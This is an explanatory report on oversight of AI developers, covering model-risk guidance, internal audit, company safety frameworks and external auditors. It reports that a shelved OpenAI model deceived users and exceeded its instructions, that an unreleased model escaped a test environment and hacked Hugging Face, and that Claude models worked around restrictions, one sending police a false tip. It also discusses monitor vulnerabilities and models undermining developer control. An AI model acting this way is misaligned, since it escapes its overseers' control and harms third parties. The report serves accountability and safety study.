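American bank regulators have described in detail how the second line should test a model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It is built around "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The regulators thought effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence.

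The people who validate the loan model should not have built it, should not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. The regulators suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their validation work and how critical and unbiased it is, which avoids rewarding them for getting models launched on time.

Competent validators understand both the mathematics and the business. Someone who knows statistics but not lending could miss that a bakery and a building firm fail for different reasons.

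Influence means that validators have the authority to challenge the builders and report to someone senior enough to get problems fixed. A good test, proposed by the regulators, is whether the bank has a record of changing models because of validation. If validators have approved 50 models without changing any, either the builders are very good or the bank is ignoring its validators.

Validators first examine the model's design and data. Once the bank is using it, they monitor it and compare its predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 9% did, something is wrong. Validators also look at how often loan officers overrule the model. If officers who regularly overrule it get better results, the model needs revision.

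The regulators explained that complaints from a model's users can't replace this work because users rarely challenge a result that benefits them. A lending team, for example, will soon object if the model turns away good customers, but may say nothing if it approves too many loans and the team earns bonuses on them.

The guidance allowed builders and users to do some of the validation, since they may be the best people to do it, as long as an independent party critically reviewed their work and did further checks.

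### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and calls for validators with expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

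The new text is more relaxed about how banks arrange this. It says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The 2011 version also said that independence should be judged by results, so this is partly a change of emphasis. But the new guidance allows a model to be used before validation is complete, with extra controls in the meantime, for reasons such as "an urgent business need", which managers in a hurry usually think they have.

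Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of its models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

The guidance applies to AI that is neither generative nor "agentic" (able to carry out tasks on its own), so it would cover the loan model. It would not cover a chatbot that advises the same businesses on their loan applications, because it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for public information on AI models, including the excluded kinds.

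The exclusion makes some sense, because validators can compare a predicted default with an actual one but have no equally clear way to score a chatbot's advice. Still, banks now have the least specific guidance for the excluded systems, which are also the ones they understand least.

The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and most fixed rules, so a bank using something like Robodebt's income averaging probably wouldn't have to treat it as a model.

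Under the new guidance, where a bank involves internal audit, the auditors should check whether the bank's system for controlling models is rigorous and whether staff follow it. They should generally not repeat the validators' work.

### Proposals for AI developers

Schuett's 2022 paper suggests how AI companies could adopt the three lines. At a research lab, the first line would run from the lead researcher on each project up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer. Schuett argues that assigning responsibility this way could expose risks that every team assumes another team is handling.

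*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for the third line at companies that build the most advanced models. Internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. The last role might be the most valuable, because warnings in the nuclear, Boeing and Robodebt cases often got no further than managers.

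Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows things down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. The last point is a serious problem in AI, because someone who has spent 20 years auditing payroll may not know whether a test for dangerous abilities was any good.

AI researchers often use "internal audit" more loosely, to mean any audit that an organisation's own staff carry out. Schuett gives the example of a 2020 paper in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors proposed that a company audit an AI system throughout its development. Verma and colleagues, who draw on Raji's work, describe such audits as checking code, training data and model quality for products a company is considering releasing.

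Auditors like these can get a faulty model fixed, but they needn't report to the board or examine how the company makes decisions. Suppose they find that a model gives useful help with making a poison, and a vice-president releases it anyway. The auditors have done their job, but an internal audit department in Schuett's sense would ask why a vice-president could overrule the finding and whether it had happened before.

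*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what an internal audit department could examine. It could audit the model, for instance by checking whether safety tests reflect the model's real behaviour. It could also audit the surrounding systems, such as the monitoring that should detect misuse, or governance, including who approves a release and who can override a safety decision.

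Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and soon out of date. Governance audits are cheaper and stay current longer, but auditors who only read policies can be badly misled. Before hackers broke into its systems in 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures, but it had not fixed the known weaknesses that the hackers used.

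Internal audits can also come too late. Companies typically audit their highest-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. An annual audit would therefore cover about three releases, and could report a fault in the first after the third was already in use. They suggest adding quick reviews when something unexpected happens, such as a release without the required safety approvals. These reviews take six to eight weeks, which is still slow for a model that is already public.

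They favour an audit chief on the company's staff who can bring in outside specialists. Employees can see secrets that the company wouldn't share with a contractor, and the specialists supply skills the audit team lacks. A company could also start with outsiders and build its own team later, as the British bank Monzo did between 2018 and 2024.

In 2022 Schuett found that the big technology companies, including Microsoft and Alphabet, all appeared to have internal audit departments, but that neither they nor smaller AI labs seemed to have adopted the Three Lines Model. Having an audit department also doesn't show that the department examines AI releases, since it may spend its time on accounts and data centres.

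Three years later, Gomez and colleagues found that AI developers mostly relied on outside tests of particular models and on security certificates. They saw little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. A company safety committee doesn't necessarily fill this gap, because its members may help make the decisions that need checking.

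The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may push companies toward internal audit. Many leading developers have committed to it. They must make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage the most serious risks adequately, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. But the company chooses who does the assessment, so it can comply without setting up an internal audit department.

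### Does internal audit work?

When Schuett looked for evidence in 2022, there seemed to be no high-quality studies of whether the Three Lines Model reduces risk, but there was some evidence on internal audit alone. One study surveyed the audit chiefs of 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited units with unaudited units in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk.

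Comparing units within one company is a good way to rule out differences between companies. But the study measured managers' impressions, not accidents or losses. Internal auditors also tend to pick the riskiest units, which have the most room to improve whether or not anyone audits them.

Other studies that Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These correlations are hard to interpret because an honest, careful chief executive might fund a good audit team and also run a company with little fraud, even if the auditors contributed nothing. The correlations can also understate the benefit of audit, because good auditors uncover fraud that bad ones miss, which makes their company look worse.

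The randomised trial of factory audits in Gujarat suggests that randomised trials of organisational changes are feasible, though Schuett thinks they aren't. A company with 60 similar units could randomly choose 30 to audit first, then count the control failures in both groups a year later. This would test internal audit within one company, but it couldn't show how often internal audit prevents a rare disaster.

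Schuett also summarises practical criticisms of the three lines. Staff in the second line may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Extra layers of checking can also make everyone less careful, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Banks had many people responsible for risk before 2008, and this did not prevent the financial crisis.

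The profession is now encouraging the lines to work more closely together. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) recommends that audit, risk and compliance staff share information and coordinate their reports, which should reduce duplicated work and expose gaps. It cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals said that the duties internal audit shares with the second line did not threaten its independence. They may be right, but they were judging their own independence, and the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment judged theirs badly.

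### When the board hears and does nothing

Suppose the audit chief of an AI company tells the board that managers overrode the safety reviewers in three of the last four releases. Internal audit is most useful in cases like this, because directors might not have learned about the overrides from anyone else. The board can then order the chief executive to stop the overrides, but it can also decide that the releases went well enough and change nothing.

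The audit chief then has few options. Under the IIA's standards, the chief's job is to give the board the facts so it can consider whether to intervene. The standards also forbid auditors to disclose confidential information to unauthorised people unless a legal or professional duty requires it. A European data protection officer can at least consult the regulator.

Internal audit also cannot reassure people outside the company, who usually won't know that it happened. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to examine a company's safety decisions as well as its models.

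Internal audit works best when the directors want to know something the managers would prefer to hide. At an AI company whose founder is chief executive and dominates the board, the auditors' separate reporting line may lead back to the founder.

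## How have AI companies done as judges of their own models?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models have each published a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, the safeguards those abilities require, and the people who decide whether to go ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write their own thresholds, run or commission the tests, and judge the results. Their frameworks don't normally require any outsider to agree to a release.

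### Who decides on a release

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and send the results to an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group. The panel decides whether the model has reached "High" capability, which significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, or "Critical" capability, which could open up a new route. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

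The panel then judges the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. The framework states that leadership can act without the panel, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the panel's members for one-year terms, so a member who objects too often may not get a second term. Companies that could replace their auditors had similar power over them.

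The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, sits above the chief executive. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The framework published two months later describes the committee's role more loosely. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision "where necessary". When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, one condition was that the committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds permitted it.

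At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The officer is an employee who also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and receives reports of violations. If a report concerns the officer, at least one board member must receive it too.

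Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. The board and the Trust normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it. The Risk Report needs their approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger rivals' models already pose.

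The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework requires a written safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level". An internal governance body must find the case adequate before the company releases the model publicly. The framework has much less detail than the other two about who makes that judgement, and it gives no outsider a veto.

| Body | Power over a release | Power over the rules |
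|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Reviews changes and recommends |
| OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate | Decides | Decides |
| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Can demand reports and halt a release | Sees material changes to the framework OpenAI uses for legal compliance |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Decides with the chief executive | Proposes changes and interprets the policy |
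| Anthropic's board | Must approve if marginal risk is central | Approves changes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve if marginal risk is central; can demand an outside review of a Risk Report | The board must consult it |

The Trust's greatest power is indirect. Trustees usually can't stop a release they dislike, but over several years they could replace the directors who keep the chief executive in place. That possibility may influence how an executive behaves, but replacing directors takes too long to stop a model due for release next week.

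Employees can raise concerns at both companies. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, promises not to retaliate, and gives its board quarterly updates on them. It also shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 staff, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. But the reporting process is for breaches of the policy, so a safety researcher who thinks a release is permitted but foolish has no formal right of appeal.

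### The model OpenAI shelved

The best evidence for self-governance is OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision on September 28, 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for instructions.

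OpenAI probably lost something by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. American bank regulators suggested judging a bank's validators by whether their work had ever changed a model, and OpenAI's internal testers meet that standard.

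They may have had an unusually easy argument to make, however. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so shelving it mostly served both OpenAI's commercial interests and the public's safety. OpenAI also had a strong model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier the same month, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model. A harder test would be a model that worked perfectly for paying customers but was dangerous to everyone else, at a time when a rival was about to overtake the company.

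One refusal is also not enough to calculate a rate. Outsiders don't know how many models the same tests would have stopped if OpenAI had applied them earlier, or how close other models came to failing. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it, so it is unclear how much the company would have said unprompted.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest planned run on hold. The company made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. That would add about $20 million to a run that would otherwise need $100 million of computing. OpenAI could have found cheaper measures if it only wanted to look careful.

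Companies also publish results that embarrass them. In July 2026 OpenAI described incidents that had led it to pause internal use of a new model. Anthropic's policy commits it to acknowledging when one of its models poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that this lets Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high while continuing to develop models.

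These disclosures are valuable, and much of the criticism in the rest of this section depends on them. A company that publishes its failures can easily look worse than one that keeps quiet. But the company still chooses most of what to publish, and it can disclose a model's failures and release the model anyway.

### Changing the rules

OpenAI's original framework allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 version dropped this limit. OpenAI said the "low" and "medium" levels had played no practical part in its safety work. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the new version still requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, though "sufficiently" is easier to interpret loosely than a fixed level.

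The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, OpenAI must confirm what the rival did, find that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions make the revision more cautious than Fortune's description of it as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model once a competitor had done so. They are good conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Safety experts disagreed about the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

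OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. It argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. That may be right, but it means a model's ability to manipulate voters no longer triggers the framework's safeguards.

The timing was more awkward in 2026. The framework stated that OpenAI had no models with Critical capability and that the company expected to update the document before it did. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might be Critical at hacking. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first,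 and OpenAI began selling the model that month with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the framework, so it apparently released its first Critical model under rules that it had just called out of date. In its favour, it did give the model the higher rating, which brought extra work and unwelcome attention, when it could have quietly decided that the evidence was inconclusive. But a company that is rewriting a standard while judging a product against it has a great deal of freedom, even if it behaves honestly.

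Outsiders can't be sure who was judging OpenAI's models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Anthropic made a bigger change of principle. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required stronger safeguards for any model that wasn't far enough below a capability threshold. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place at once, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. It committed to doing this regardless of what its competitors did.

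Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

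This is a serious argument, because the benefit of one company's pause does depend on what its rivals do. But every leading company can make it at the same time, each pointing to the others. Anthropic also judges whether the argument applies to itself, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that it does.

Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it relaxed the rule before the rule required it to stop, though it expected that this might happen. It kept one firm promise, which means little while a rival is close behind. If the company develops a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

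Anthropic added some oversight in exchange. It introduced public Risk Reports and now requires the board and the Trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk. An outside firm will also check once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were wise. The policy has changed four more times since February. Some of those changes were no doubt minor, but anyone trying to hold Anthropic to its policy first has to establish which version was in force.

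### Incidents that surfaced late

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on that model. According to Constantin's report on the rewritten safety rules, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

That explanation is honest, and it shows a weakness in self-assessment. OpenAI decided how closely to watch the model based on its own estimate of the model's abilities, so when the estimate was wrong, OpenAI switched off the monitoring that might have revealed the mistake. A second assessor with its own estimate might have insisted on monitoring.

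OpenAI has since tried to fix this with new monitoring that checks every token, or fragment of text, a model processes and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November the monitoring covered all internal uses in which a model has access to tools. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described these measures and acknowledged that isolated test environments alone could not contain its most capable models.

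On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

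In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". When one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests went wrong the same month, the institute noticed the problem within about three days and published an account a week later.

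Anthropic deserves credit for searching its records and publishing what it found, since the police apparently hadn't realised that the tip came from an AI. Still, it is a bad sign that a company with a strong reputation for safety took two months to find a false message to a public website, which is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks at the log. Something subtler could take longer to find or never be found.

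### Models at work before outsiders see them

Safety frameworks focus mostly on public release, but companies often use a new model internally first. This lets a few thousand employees find its faults before millions of customers do. It also means the model can write code and run experiments for the company before anyone outside has examined it.

Anthropic warns in its own policy that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. A company that checks a model only on the day of its release might be relying on evidence that an earlier model helped produce.

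Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has already analysed. The deadline runs from that determination, even if staff were already using the model. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the model crosses a much higher threshold and the public report leaves out important information.

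The higher threshold is automated AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of progress in one. In its example, if normal progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9 each year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81. A model could transform the company's work well before reaching this threshold, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has reached it.

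OpenAI's framework covers agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance in capability. Its new model was already in use internally when the company paused that use in July, so it had initially passed the internal checks. On September 28, the day it confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run of this kind continues. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

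Brundage and colleagues recommend that outside auditors also examine how a company uses its models internally, because a model can cause harm even if the company never sells access to it.

### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Before that, a company could break its own framework without breaking any law written for AI. Developers that materially change their framework must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

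OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The law doesn't set the risk thresholds, so the framework defines its own tiers and leaves OpenAI to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework. Material changes go to the Foundation's safety committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's approval.

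SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to secretly ignore its framework, but does little to stop the company from openly weakening it. A company can legally change a promise it finds inconvenient, as long as it then publishes its reasons. This is still an improvement, because journalists, customers and legislators can read those reasons and object.

SB 53's incident rules also leave out a lot. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The reporting duty covers harms such as injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, but almost certainly not a false tip to the police.

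The most useful part of SB 53 may be its protection for whistleblowers. Employees who assess safety risks can report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and the law bars the company from punishing them for it. A similar protected way to report might have helped the insiders who spotted the problems at Boeing and in Robodebt.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let someone other than the company judge the release itself. The final version left out that prohibition.

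The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and also asks each company to write its own framework. It goes further by requiring companies to report to the Commission's AI Office on each of their riskiest models and, in many cases, to bring in independent evaluators. Since August 2026 the AI Act has also allowed the Commission to test these models itself, restrict their sale and fine their makers. Of the authorities described here, the Commission is the best placed to overrule a company's judgement of its own model.

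It may soon use those powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked the companies how they contain and test their models.

The companies have a plausible defence. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover such tests. But the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test stops being laboratory work when the agent attacks a stranger's computer. The companies could reply that "real world conditions" refers to planned trials of a product, not to accidents. If the companies are right, European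 law regulates models least before they go on the market, which is when these incidents happened.

### An outside scorecard

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on eight companies under 35 indicators. A panel of independent experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

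Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans.

The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades. The institute has called for a halt to developing the most powerful AI, and a panel chosen by someone less worried about the technology might have given every company a higher grade. The choice of panel is less likely to explain the gap between the top three and the rest, though part of that gap may reflect how much each company publishes. The grades also predate Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment, OpenAI's first Critical model and all the incidents of 2026.

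Like most outside assessments, the index relied largely on what the companies chose to disclose. The panel could read that a company monitors its models, for example, but it couldn't check whether the monitoring was always on.

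## Are auditors hired by AI companies independent?

On September 29, 2026, six companies promised to bring in auditors who can search their logs. Such an auditor could check whether a company's monitoring was switched on on a given day, which outsiders can't tell from published documents. The promise is in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, SpaceX's AI company. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

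The accord lets each company choose and pay its own auditor. Pollution auditors in Gujarat worked under the same arrangement before the experiment there, and they routinely falsified their readings.

### What the companies promised

The accord is two pages long and commits each company to four layers of checks, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

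- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

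This is close to the three lines that banks use, with an outside auditor added. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

For now, nobody can enforce the accord's commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and get into such complex models, although the accord includes a promise to let auditors do that. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism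 and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
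| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying |

Because the auditor arrives a month before the standards are due, a company might reasonably ask it to help write them, and the auditor would then be checking its own work.

### What the accord leaves open

The phrase "operating as intended" matters because the company decides what it intends. If a company designs its monitoring to review one in 20 of the tasks its AI agents carry out, an auditor who finds in the logs that it did so can report that the control works. That report would be correct even if an agent attacked someone else's server during a task that wasn't reviewed. A tougher auditor could also criticise the design, but the accord doesn't require it.

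Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. In her example, a firm helps design a company's controls, agrees to examine only a narrow part of them, and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for a verdict on the whole system.

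Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, and Fortune disclosed this above her article. Stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring Schellman business and keep out cheaper competitors. But anyone who reads the four commitments can see the gaps she describes.

An auditor from another firm, A-LIGN, has also asked for rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. That is plausible. If a thorough audit costs $2 million, a superficial one costs $200,000, and both satisfy the accord, a company will pay the difference only if it strongly wants accurate findings.

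It is also unclear who will be qualified to do these audits. Desai thinks that accountants understand internal controls and evidence, that AI researchers understand how models behave and how attackers misuse them, and that neither skill is enough for the whole job. Accountants are already entering the field, and their American institute now offers a joint product that adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents to a standard security examination.

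The accord sends the auditor's report to the board committee but gives the public and the government no right to see it. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses most attacks, a hospital that uses the company's model may not find out.

The accord also doesn't set a date by which an audit must finish. A company that hires an auditor on December 31 meets the deadline, even if the auditor doesn't report until two more generations of models have come out.

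### How much can an audit establish?

Brundage and colleagues tried to answer this question in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published eight months before the accord. In an audit, as they define it, a third party with deep and secure access to private information rigorously checks whether a company's safety claims are true and its practices meet relevant standards. Because the word "audit" can cover almost anything, they propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

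The lowest level is an audit of a particular system over a limited period. The auditor sees some private information but still relies heavily on what the company says. The best outside evaluations were roughly at this level when the paper came out. The paper treats the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, the auditor has more access, relies less on the company's statements, and examines how the company is run as well as the model itself.

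The top two levels are meant to be reliable even if the company is trying to deceive its auditor. The fourth level calls for continuous checking that is strong enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty. Nobody can do this yet. An auditor would need, for instance, a way to confirm that a company had disclosed all of its training runs, because the company could leave one off the list.

These levels describe how much an auditor can see, but an auditor who sees everything can still be biased. The paper therefore also proposes safeguards covering who selects and pays the auditor, staff who move between auditor and company, and auditors who sell consulting to the companies they audit.

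Disclosure is a more modest approach. The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. It helps readers spot a compromised assessment, but they still have to decide how much a disclosed conflict matters. Admitting a conflict also doesn't necessarily make an assessor less biased.

The accord doesn't refer to any of these levels. A company could satisfy it with an audit at the lowest one.

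### What evaluators have been allowed to see and publish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has worked with the leading companies longer than almost anyone, and its terms have improved considerably since it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under confidentiality agreements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* later said that the group had not "audited" either model. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, no formal assurance that its results would affect the companies' decisions, and too little access for a proper evaluation.

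By 2025 METR could publish its findings, with limits. It had about four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release that August, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. Anthropic gave METR more information for a review of the company's report on sabotage risks. METR received an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, samples of the data behind earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 fell below a danger threshold. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions its conclusions would most depend on, but it couldn't publish the answers, so readers had to trust METR that they were good enough.

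Outside reviews of this kind can have an effect. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The second took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report. METR also explained how it did the review and how the versions differed.

Evaluators have also found vulnerabilities that insiders missed. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, after a three-week test with a researcher from Redwood Research. If one or two outsiders could find new vulnerabilities in three weeks, the companies' own teams probably hadn't looked hard enough, or had stopped noticing them.

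Speed is a problem, however. METR published its review of the February report on May 8 and its two reviews of the August report on October 20 and November 5. New models come out so often that a three-month review may describe a model about to be replaced.

### Evaluators inside the building

Companies have since begun to let evaluators work in their offices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon pledged the same. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training and talk to the engineers, which makes it harder for the company to show evaluators only what reflects well on it.

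Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started. Anthropic believes evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess. It says it admits outsiders instead of publishing everything because some of the material would help criminals and some, such as details of its training, would help competitors.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The terms vary between assessors:

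| Assessor | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Assess risks, with access like an employee's | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
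| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Findings go to OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

METR will also examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

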